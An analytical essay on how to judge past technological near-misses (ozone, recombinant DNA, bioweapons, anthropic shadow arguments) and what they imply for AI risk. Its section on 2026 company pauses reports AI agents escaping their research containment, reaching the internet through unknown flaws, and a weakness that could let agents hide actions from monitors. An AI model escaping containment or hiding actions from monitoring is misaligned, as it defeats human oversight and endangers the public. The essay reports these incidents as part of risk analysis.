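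According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 space shuttle launches, whereas the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew safely 24 times before *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers' figure. Those flights therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of less than 1.3, while the loss of the twenty-fifth flight favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of a thousand.

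### What luck means when the physics is fixed

Nobody could have ignited the atmosphere in 1945. People were unsure how nitrogen would behave, but there was no objective chance of a different outcome, so humanity was not lucky if luck requires such a chance. The weather over Bikini was more like a matter of chance. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the high winds differed from the forecast by about ten degrees in the wrong direction, but on another morning they could have differed in the right one.

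Teller described the other kind of luck in an October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi. He thought the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at the first atomic test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had extrapolated further from what they knew. The air was the same in both cases, so by risk he meant how uncertain the physicists were about whether it would ignite.

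Going ahead without knowing whether a technology is safe is a risk even if it turns out to be safe, because ignorance and chance have the same effect over many cases. Suppose a pharmacist has a thousand identical-looking pills and knows that one is poisonous. Each pill is already either safe or deadly, but if she hands them all out, somebody will still die. Similarly, if inventors go ahead whenever the evidence leaves a one in a thousand chance of disaster, roughly one in a thousand of their projects will end in disaster, even though the laws of physics settled each result in advance.

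The comparison depends on the one in a thousand being right, and nobody has the kind of count for dangerous inventions that the pharmacist has for poisonous pills. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a method of estimating risk against smaller, more common events, which provide enough results to compare with the predictions. The 1954 bomb tests are a rough check of this kind. They suggest that the designers were too confident, but not that they consistently underestimated the danger, since the Koon explosion was much smaller than they expected.

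Ignorance also matters less when people have checked for the danger. By the time of the first atomic test, the physicists had good reasons to think the air would not burn, and most of their safety came from knowing this. But companies sold CFCs for four decades without anyone asking what the chemicals did to ozone. It was luck that the damage built up slowly enough to notice, because nobody had done anything to ensure that it would.

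### Measuring how close an escape was

Anyone can imagine a frightening version of any invention. If flour had exploded with the force of a nuclear bomb, the first baker would have destroyed his village, but it would be strange to call the invention of bread a narrow escape. An escape was narrow only if the disastrous alternative could easily have been true, so we need some way to measure how easily.

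Price discusses a version of this objection. If even a tiny chance of a terrible disaster matters, anyone who describes a terrible enough disaster could stop us from doing anything. He answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. Ord and colleagues consider whether their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of a way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

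These replies suggest measuring a past danger by the probability that a well-informed person would have given to the disaster at the time. By that measure, an exploding loaf was never a possibility worth considering, while igniting the atmosphere was a real possibility when Teller first raised it and a remote one after the calculations.

Another measure is how much would have had to be different for disaster to occur, and by that measure humanity was nowhere near it. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The sea would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, more than a million times that of Castle Bravo.

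The ozone layer had a closer escape. Bostrom's easy nukes would have required different physics, but bromine refrigerants would have required only a different decision by chemical companies, some of which did make bromine compounds for fire extinguishers. Chlorine is much more abundant and cheaper than bromine, though, so companies had a strong reason to choose it that had nothing to do with ozone.

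A fair account of luck should also include alternatives that would have been better for us. If splitting a uranium atom had released fewer neutrons, there would be no chain reaction and no atomic bombs. If lithium-7 had been as inert as Bravo's designers believed, the explosion would have been much smaller. Someone who lists only the ways nature might have been more dangerous will always conclude that humanity was lucky.

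### What these escapes add to the count

These cases add little to the list of dangerous technologies that people have survived, because well-informed people already thought a burning atmosphere or a collider disaster was very unlikely.

They are better evidence about how people discover dangers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a delay like the forty years with CFCs has a 50% chance if companies rarely check their products for global side effects and a 10% chance if they usually do. Learning about the delay should then multiply the odds that they rarely check by five, so a case in which everyone survived can still be a reason to worry more. The ignition and collider studies are evidence in the other direction, because physicists thought of those dangers and investigated them before most of the public had heard of them.

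As with the atomic bomb, some leading AI scientists have warned of catastrophe in advance. But Konopinski and his colleagues could assume the worst about every collision and still show that a fusion reaction in the atmosphere would die out. Nobody has a similar worst-case calculation for AI systems more capable than people.

This makes ignoring the risk hard to justify. Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. If an argument that AI is safe has even a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in ten thousand to meet that limit. Many experts would put that chance much higher for AI, though not for colliders.

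The possibility of a mistake gives no such reason to raise an estimate that is already moderate. Ord and colleagues note that it might change 10% to 10.001%. When the estimate is near-certain disaster, the possibility of a mistake is a reason to lower it. If someone argues that AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, and there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, most of our chance of survival comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

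## Whether low danger or deliberate prevention explains survival

The ozone layer survived partly because people were lucky enough to have time to notice the damage, and partly because governments then banned the chemicals responsible. A technology can avoid causing a catastrophe because it was never very dangerous or because people prevented the worst outcomes, and counting the technologies humanity has survived does not show which explanation is correct.

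### Two explanations for one record

Let *h* be the chance that a technology causes a catastrophe if nobody tries to prevent one. Let *m* be the share of that chance that people remove by deliberate action, or mitigation. The chance of a catastrophe is then

*h*(1 − *m*)

The table compares two explanations of the same record. The last column applies each to a new technology that is just as dangerous in itself, but where people remove only 30% of the danger.

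| Explanation | *h* | *m* in the past | Past chance of catastrophe | Chance for the new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Prevention | 10% | 90% | 1% | 7% |

Humanity had a 95% chance of surviving five such technologies under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, and it would still be 1 after five hundred survivals. Yet the new technology is ten times as dangerous if prevention is the right explanation. Someone who finds the two explanations equally plausible should put its risk at about 4%, roughly four times the past rate.

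The size of *m* depends on how likely people are to notice a danger in time and how much of it they then remove. If they have a 50% chance of noticing and would then remove 60% of the danger, *m* is 30%.

To choose between the explanations, we need to know what people did about particular dangers and what would have happened if they had done nothing.

### The ozone layer

In 1987, two years after British researchers reported the ozone hole, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting the production of CFCs and related chemicals. They later tightened the limits into a near-total ban, and every country has joined the treaty.

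*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and their production grew by 3% a year. Compared with 1980, that world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed constant until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years. Anyone measuring only that part of the atmosphere would have seen seventy years of apparent safety before the collapse.

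A later simulation, which also modelled the oceans and the chemistry of the lower atmosphere, gave similar results. Egorova, Sedlacek and colleagues (2023), in *Montreal Protocol's impact on the ozone layer and climate*, found that without the protocol about 80% of the ozone would be gone by the end of the century. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and by 2100 they would have added up to 2.5°C of warming. The University of Exeter's *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* describes another study, which accounted for the damage ultraviolet light would do to plants and also estimated 2.5°C of warming.

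Both simulations of the ozone layer assume that growth of 3% a year would have continued for decades, doubling about every 23 years, no matter how badly people were getting sunburned. That is hard to believe, because people would probably have reacted at some point without a treaty, and some reacted before there was one. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), from an American environmental policy institute, charts the effect of Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning and call for a boycott alongside that of the treaty. The simulations therefore exaggerate what the treaty achieved by itself. They are a fairer measure of *m*, because a boycott or a late ban would also have been mitigation.

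They also give little information about deaths, so the evidence that people saved the ozone layer is much stronger than the evidence that doing so prevented human extinction.

The benefits are still hard to see. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that this year's hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because of unusual weather over Antarctica. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, says it could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of the chemicals as in 2000. The US agency NOAA expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. That date may be optimistic, because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials. The exemption assumed that only about 0.5% would leak, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial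 Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that these emissions are slowing the recovery.

Even so, ozone is the clearest case for deliberate prevention as the explanation. Chemists understood how the damage happened, satellites and balloons measured it, and levels of the responsible chemicals in the air began to decline after governments restricted them.

### Recombinant DNA

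In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Berg's group feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The riskier experiments required special laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

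No epidemic followed, as we would expect under either explanation. But American regulators began relaxing the rules in 1978, and scientists have since done an enormous number of these experiments, many with much lighter precautions. If the original rules had removed 90% of a real danger, dropping them would have made each experiment ten times as dangerous. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of this work had harmed public health. Most biologists now think the hazard was low from the start.

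Stopping was still reasonable, because nobody knew this in 1974. Asilomar is also a rare example of something close to what Ćirković recommends, steering research away from a danger before it appears. It shows that scientists will sometimes stop their own work because it worries them, but not that they can prevent a catastrophe, since there was probably none to prevent. The pause also lasted less than a year, at a time when few laboratories could do the work and hardly anyone was making money from it.

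### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Countries that join promise not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

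People avoided a biological war even though the treaty failed to stop the largest programme in the world. The treaty may have discouraged other countries, but it can't be the main reason the Soviet Union never used its weapons. More likely reasons are that it already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and that a contagious disease could have spread back and killed its own citizens.

The contrast with ozone suggests that treaties work better when outsiders can check compliance. Anyone can sample the air for CFCs, but nobody could detect a Soviet anthrax laboratory that way. When some factories in eastern China illegally resumed making one CFC, scientists detected the extra gas at monitoring stations, and emissions fell again after they published their findings.

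Bostrom emphasizes luck, but he also gives treaties and other efforts against proliferation part of the credit for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch for enriched uranium because it is so hard to make. Luck and prevention therefore partly overlap as explanations, since a lucky fact about nature can make prevention possible.

### Technologies that people held back

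AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases where people gave up a technology that seemed worth having, which pessimists sometimes claim never happens. Its case studies include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight) and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. All three had serious supporters and apparent benefits, yet regulators, ethics committees or public opposition greatly limited them in many countries. Katja Grace, who founded the group, has made a similar point about human cloning and genetic modification.

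These cases show that restraint is possible and make a high value of *m* more believable for AI. But AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted, so its list doesn't show how often resistance succeeds.

The list is also poor evidence that people restrain the right technologies. Many experts think nuclear power is safer than the coal power people used instead, and challenge trials might have saved lives during the Covid pandemic. If societies restrain harmless technologies about as readily as dangerous ones, we can infer little about how dangerous a technology was from the fact that it was restrained, and we have less reason to expect that people will restrain the next dangerous one.

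### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that when people prevent a disaster, others conclude that it was never going to happen. In terms of the formula, they see a low *h*(1 − *m*), forget about *m*, and decide that *h* must have been low.

The usual example is the millennium bug. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared they would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing them. Very little went wrong, and many people decided the threat had been a hoax.

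The sceptics' one good argument was that countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few problems. If repairs explained why so little went wrong at the New Year, countries that made fewer of them should have had more problems. Engineers replied that these countries had benefited from software others had already fixed, and that their own computers controlled less. Both explanations are plausible, so the comparison lowers our estimate of *h* without showing that the repairs were pointless.

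The paradox is also easy to abuse. People can credit a useless precaution for the absence of a disaster, and someone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can always say that the warning prevented it. Anyone who credits prevention should be able to explain how it worked and show that it changed the supposed cause of the disaster. Ideally, they should also be able to point to a place or period with less prevention and more harm.

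The Montreal Protocol meets the first two of these demands very well, and the simulations are a reasonable substitute for the third. Asilomar fails the third, because harm did not increase as precautions became weaker. Together, the cases are a problem both for the view that experts' warnings have usually been right and people then averted the danger, and for the view that every quiet outcome was a false alarm. These were the two best-known scientific warnings of the 1970s about new technology, and they turned out quite differently, but everyone survived both, so survival alone could not have distinguished them.

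### The optimists' best use of these cases

An optimist can accept that people prevented some past disasters and still find the record reassuring, because she cares about the whole product *h*(1 − *m*), and the record is evidence about that. If AI resembles past technologies in both its danger and how well people respond to it, its risk in the example above is 1%, whether low danger or deliberate prevention explains past survival.

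She can add that people try harder when the danger is greater. Suppose a technology has a 50% hazard instead of 10%, but fear leads people to remove 98% of the danger instead of 90%. The chance of catastrophe is 1% in both cases. People who build a dangerous technology usually face the consequences themselves, which gives them a strong reason to respond.

This argument is better than the claim that every past warning was a panic, because it explains why disasters didn't happen and is fair to the pessimists who raised the alarm. Under this argument, someone who warns about AI may even be doing what has kept people safe.

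Its weakness is that people respond to the danger they can see, which may differ from the actual danger. They also respond much less when doing so is expensive, as with climate change. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) covers a United Nations report from October, which concludes that decades of insufficient action have made a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable. To stay on the report's lowest path, countries would have to cut emissions by 18% between 2025 and 2030. Their latest pledges, if all kept, would cut them by 5% to 8%.

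The governments that dealt with CFCs have not done the same with carbon dioxide, despite decades of warnings. So no single value of *m* describes how well humanity responds to danger, and an estimate for AI depends on which of these cases AI resembles.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Four conditions made CFCs relatively easy to deal with.

| Condition | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Advanced AI |
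|---|---|---|---|
| Visible early harm | The ozone hole | Rising temperatures | Security incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Time to respond | Decades | Decades | Unknown |
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | Nearly everyone | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Cheap substitutes | For most uses | For some uses | None that can do everything a more capable AI could |

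Of the conditions that make deliberate prevention easier, AI best meets the need for a small number of producers. Training the most capable systems takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies can do it, and governments know who they are. But matching any given level of ability gets cheaper over time, so a rule that covers only today's leaders would soon leave others free to build systems as capable as today's best.

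Chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, and some expected to profit from a ban. An AI company that gives up a more capable system has no equivalent replacement to sell, although it can keep selling its existing systems. Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks slowing down might even benefit the companies financially, because each new model costs far more than the last. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports his argument, and also that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day in November when it announced a delay. The rise may have had other causes, since a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index on the same day.

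Time is the most uncertain of the four. The ozone layer deteriorated over decades, and scientists could estimate how quickly. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much time people would have to stop an AI system after the first clear sign that it was dangerous.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced systems in 2026 after its AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold, and that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. The new monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work required.

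The Associated Press reported the second pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). Before ending the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their actions from its monitors.

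Outsiders were less able to judge. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this.

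These pauses are evidence that *m* is above zero for AI, since the company noticed a problem and gave something up to deal with it. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the September pause hurt its competitive position. The pauses are also evidence about *h*, because a company that was sure its systems were harmless would have had no reason to stop. They should make someone who thought AI needed no safeguards more worried, and somewhat reassure someone who expected companies to ignore every warning.

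Company policies have moved in the other direction. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), the company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

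Nine months later, Anthropic still chose to pause, putting off pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety first.

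This is the best evidence so far that a leading company will act before something goes wrong, and it shows that a company can drop a pledge and still do what it had pledged. The delay is only partial, though. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the lost time. It also reports that Anthropic is moving more than a hundred additional employees to safety and security work and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

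Competition limits how long any company can wait by itself to make its AI safe. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By comparison, rich countries took about nine years after signing the Montreal Protocol to stop making most CFCs. If making advanced AI safe requires years of work, a company that waited until the work was done would fall far behind competitors that didn't wait.

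Governments could remove this problem by making everyone wait. So far, the American government has preferred voluntary promises. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes an agreement between President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the accord provides for outside audits, but it has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face little more than embarrassment.

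Amodei argues that only a law can make sure every company complies, and he wants regulators to be able to block dangerous models. Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its smaller competitors, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. The companies also may not be free to agree to slow down on their own, because doing so could count as illegal collusion. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be allowed.

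## Whether an AI catastrophe would leave anyone to record it

Humanity may have survived its technologies because they posed little danger or because people deliberately prevented catastrophe. Some people think survival needs no explanation, because nobody could have observed anything else. On this view, the record of surviving past technologies is worthless as evidence, because any civilization that looks back on its history will find that it survived, whether it was safe or extremely lucky.

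*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this objection against people who dismiss warnings about AI because earlier prophecies of doom failed. We find out that a prophet was wrong only if we survive, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job". The post takes the idea from a paper about natural disasters.

### The anthropic shadow

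*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people will underestimate the risk of a disaster that could have prevented them from existing if they estimate that risk from how often such disasters have happened. For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have left no one to look for it. The lack of such a crater therefore does not show that asteroids of that size are rare. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no present observer could find.

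Their main example is a huge volcanic eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. They assume a 50% chance of such an eruption in any million years and a 10% chance that humans would survive it.

Imagine two hundred planets like this. A hundred have an eruption, and people survive on ten of those. People also survive on all hundred planets without one. That makes 110 planets with somebody on them, and only ten of these have an eruption in their past, which is 1 in 11. The true chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. In symbols, if *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* is the chance of surviving one, the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is

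*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*) = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11

The deadlier a type of disaster is, the more the historical record understates how often it happens. If nobody could survive it, no observer would ever find one in their past, however common it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

They were writing mainly about natural disasters, and they say deep history usually provides little evidence about dangers that people create. They also think other kinds of evidence can avoid the problem. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance that a black hole will hit the Earth from what they know about nearby stars, without relying on the fact that none has hit it yet.

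The factor of 5.5 can't correct the technology record, because no invention has caused extinction and 5.5 times zero is zero. The argument matters for AI only through its more general claim that survivors can learn nothing from having survived.

### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas accepts that survivors would find an eruption only 1 time in 11. But that calculation starts from the true chance and works out what survivors will see. Someone estimating a danger has the opposite problem, since she knows what she has seen and wants to know the true chance. Thomas solves her problem in three steps:

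1. Life is more likely to last a long time if deadly disasters are rare, so long survival is evidence that they are rare.
2. If we take survival for granted, the number of past disasters suggests a true rate higher than the one we observe. With a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, for instance, one eruption in every eleven periods is what survivors would typically see if the true chance were 50%.
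3. These two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a good estimate after all, provided the record is long enough.

To see the cancellation in numbers, suppose people have survived eleven periods with one eruption in total and want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per period.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
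|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | The low chance, by about 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that people survived | 39% | 10% | The high chance, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | The low chance, by about 72 to 1 |

One head in eleven coin tosses also favours a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by 72 to 1, so the deadliness of the eruptions has made no difference. Someone who considered only the second row would think the evidence favoured the high chance. Thomas thinks this is roughly the mistake behind the anthropic shadow, although he finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues are claiming. He compares the mistake to trusting a negative medical test without considering how likely the patient was to have the disease before the test.

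### A witness on Mars

Thomas also answers the worry that survivors could only have observed their own survival. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens to wipe out the population. Jill has studied Earth's whole history. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, she would still have been alive to learn about it.

Jill finds that Earth has lasted for many generations with few eruptions and no fatal ones. She can conclude that eruptions are rare, because her own existence never depended on them. Jack can know the same history, and the only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given everything else they both know, the chance of turning out to be Jack or Jill does not depend on whether eruptions are rare or common. Learning that he is Jack should therefore not change his estimate, and he should agree with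 Jill.

Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, but Thomas replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on other evidence we could have had.

Thomas expects people to dispute part of this because fatal eruptions affect how many people ever exist, and some theories about how to reason from one's own existence imply that Jill should not treat such events like ordinary coin tosses. He would rather keep the ordinary rules of chance and revise the theories to fit them. It would be strange if nobody could estimate a coin's bias without first considering how its tosses might affect the world's population.

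If he is right, the physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider may have been right to count the Earth's survival as evidence. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid observation selection by using the date when the Earth formed instead. For disasters that would destroy the Earth and everything near it, Thomas finds that their method rules out an average gap between disasters of less than 2.5 billion years, at 95% confidence. Using the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang gives a stronger result, ruling out an average gap below about 4.5 billion years.

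### Green skies and loaded guns

Two writers on online forums had already reached similar conclusions. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford imagines a planet where disasters never kill everyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer disasters than the true rate would predict. But if they already know how many disasters there have been, they learn nothing more about the rate from the colour of the sky. Crisford could not find a convincing reason why being alive should differ from seeing a blue sky. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues more broadly that this kind of selection can affect any set of things and has no special connection to observers.

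A reader of *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* made the same argument with a coin and a coloured tile. The post's author replied by imagining an assassin who kills everyone about to get more heads than expected. A survivor who knew about the assassin would know that their estimate of the chance of heads was too low.

The point about the assassin is correct, but he is a poor model of a natural disaster. He has to know the coin's true bias to decide whom to kill, so surviving him is evidence about the bias beyond what the tosses provide. An eruption is no more likely to kill everyone when eruptions are common than when they are rare.

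Crisford also considers the claim that we should never be surprised to exist, since we could not have observed our own absence. He tests it with a game of Russian roulette that uses two identical-looking guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You choose one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If you learned nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But people who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive about one time in 1,000, because they must use the dangerous gun once. A commenter who had defended the opposite view later withdrew his argument.

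Jessica Taylor tests the claim on the Cold War. The two leading theories of how to reason from one's own existence are the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, you also consider yourself more likely to live in a universe with many observers than in one with few. People who believe in the anthropic shadow might hope that at least one theory supports them.

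Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, supposes that a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that both are equally plausible in advance. People then find that they have survived one. Under both the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption, they should now favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because 90% of low-risk worlds survive and only 1% of high-risk ones do. The self-indication assumption favours low-risk worlds from the start because they have more people, but under both assumptions the probability of the higher risk falls to about 1.1%.

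These are Taylor's invented numbers, so the result is not an estimate of how dangerous the Cold War was.

### How the shadow could return

Crisford finds that the shadow argument works if we further assume that there are very many inhabited worlds and that we should reason as if we were random members of a group that includes only observers at the same point in history as us. Philosophers call this group a reference class, but "observer class" is clearer because the group contains observers, not past cases.

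Suppose a thousand planets each go through a cold war with Taylor's chances of extinction. About ten survive if the risk is high, and about nine hundred if it is low. In both cases, there will be survivors who look back on a cold war and wonder how dangerous it was.

If our observer class includes only people who live after a cold war, everybody in it has survived one, whatever the risk. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so survival is no evidence about the risk. But suppose the class also includes people who lived before the cold wars, and that each planet has as many people before its cold war as after it, if it survives. If the risk is high, only about 1% of the class lives afterwards, compared with about 47% if it is low. Finding ourselves after a cold war then favours low risk by about 48 to 1.

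The forum essay *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* defends something like the anthropic shadow for nuclear war. It argues that if alternate versions of the Earth exist, many of them have already had a global nuclear catastrophe, which makes our own survival weaker evidence that the nuclear age is stable. This could be true only with a suitable observer class, because many worlds make it likely that someone survives without making survival likely in any particular world.

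The observer class that this argument needs is hard to justify. Crisford doesn't know what "the same point in history" would mean for aliens, whose history we could measure from the formation of their planet, the origin of life or the beginning of language. He also points out that the anthropic shadow fails a test Bostrom himself proposed, which is to trust this kind of reasoning only when its conclusions don't depend much on the choice of observer class.

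A defender of the anthropic shadow could instead choose the smallest possible reference class. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) argues that any class must include at least everyone whose experience is indistinguishable from yours. If the class includes nobody else, everyone in it remembers surviving. But in a large enough universe, somebody also sees a fair coin land heads a hundred times in a row. If a theory only has to predict that somebody sees what you see, no experiment could teach anyone anything. Keeping the anthropic shadow does not justify accepting that conclusion. The paper adds that even this smallest class may include strange observers, such as simulated ones, whom we would rather leave out.

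More likely than not, then, survivors can treat their survival as ordinary evidence about risk. But philosophers have not settled how people should reason from their own existence, so it is worth asking how much would change if the anthropic shadow were real.

### Who would remain after an AI catastrophe

Not every AI catastrophe would cause human extinction, and even one that did might leave something that could look back on it. The table sorts AI catastrophes by who or what would remain.

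| What remains | Who on Earth could observe what happened | Evidence from its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that thinks | Nobody | Ordinary evidence, unless the shadow is real |
| AI systems that are not observers | Nobody | Ordinary evidence, unless the shadow is real |
| AI systems that are observers | The AI systems | Ordinary evidence |
| Humans who have lost control | Humans | Ordinary evidence, if people would notice |
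| Humans after mass death | Humans | Ordinary evidence |

Selection could hide an AI catastrophe from every observer on Earth in only two cases. In the first, an AI system might help to spread a disease that kills everyone and then stop working when the power fails. In the second, machines might keep running factories for centuries without experiencing anything. Even if their computers contained a complete account of human history, nobody would be there to read it.

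If an AI catastrophe killed half of humanity, the survivors would know about it. People might take longer to realize that they had permanently lost control of the future, especially if they still held elections and went to work. This delay would not be an observation selection effect, because those people would still be alive and could in principle find out.

Taylor reports an argument by Michael Vassar about catastrophes that leave survivors. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. So if the danger of nuclear war were very high, most people who live after the invention of nuclear weapons would also live after a nuclear war. The fact that we have not had one is therefore evidence that the danger was lower, even for someone who believes in the anthropic shadow. The same reasoning applies to AI if AI catastrophes usually leave survivors.

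Suppose a pessimistic estimate gave AI a 20% chance of having caused a catastrophe by now. This is probably too high, since people have had powerful AI for only a short time, but it makes the arithmetic easy. Out of a hundred worlds, eighty have had no AI catastrophe. If one catastrophe in ten kills everyone, two worlds have nobody left and eighteen have survivors. Of the ninety-eight worlds with people in them, eighty (82%) have had no AI catastrophe.

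On this pessimistic view, someone who ignored selection would put the chance of a clean record at 80%. Even if the shadow is real, it changes the likelihood ratio against the pessimistic view only from 0.80 to 0.82. But if nine in ten catastrophes kill everyone, people survive in only 82 of 100 worlds, and 98% of those worlds have a clean record. The shadow can therefore seriously weaken the evidence from the AI record only if most AI catastrophes would kill everyone.

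### How hard it would be to leave no survivors

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that killing everyone would be very hard because there are so many people, spread so widely. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that even if an AI set off nuclear weapons over the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. An AI that tried to overheat the planet with powerful greenhouse gases would have to hide their production from international monitors.

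If Vermeer is right, most AI catastrophes would leave survivors to record them, so survivorship bias hides little of the AI record. Extinction would then be less likely, but an AI could still do enormous damage without killing everyone.

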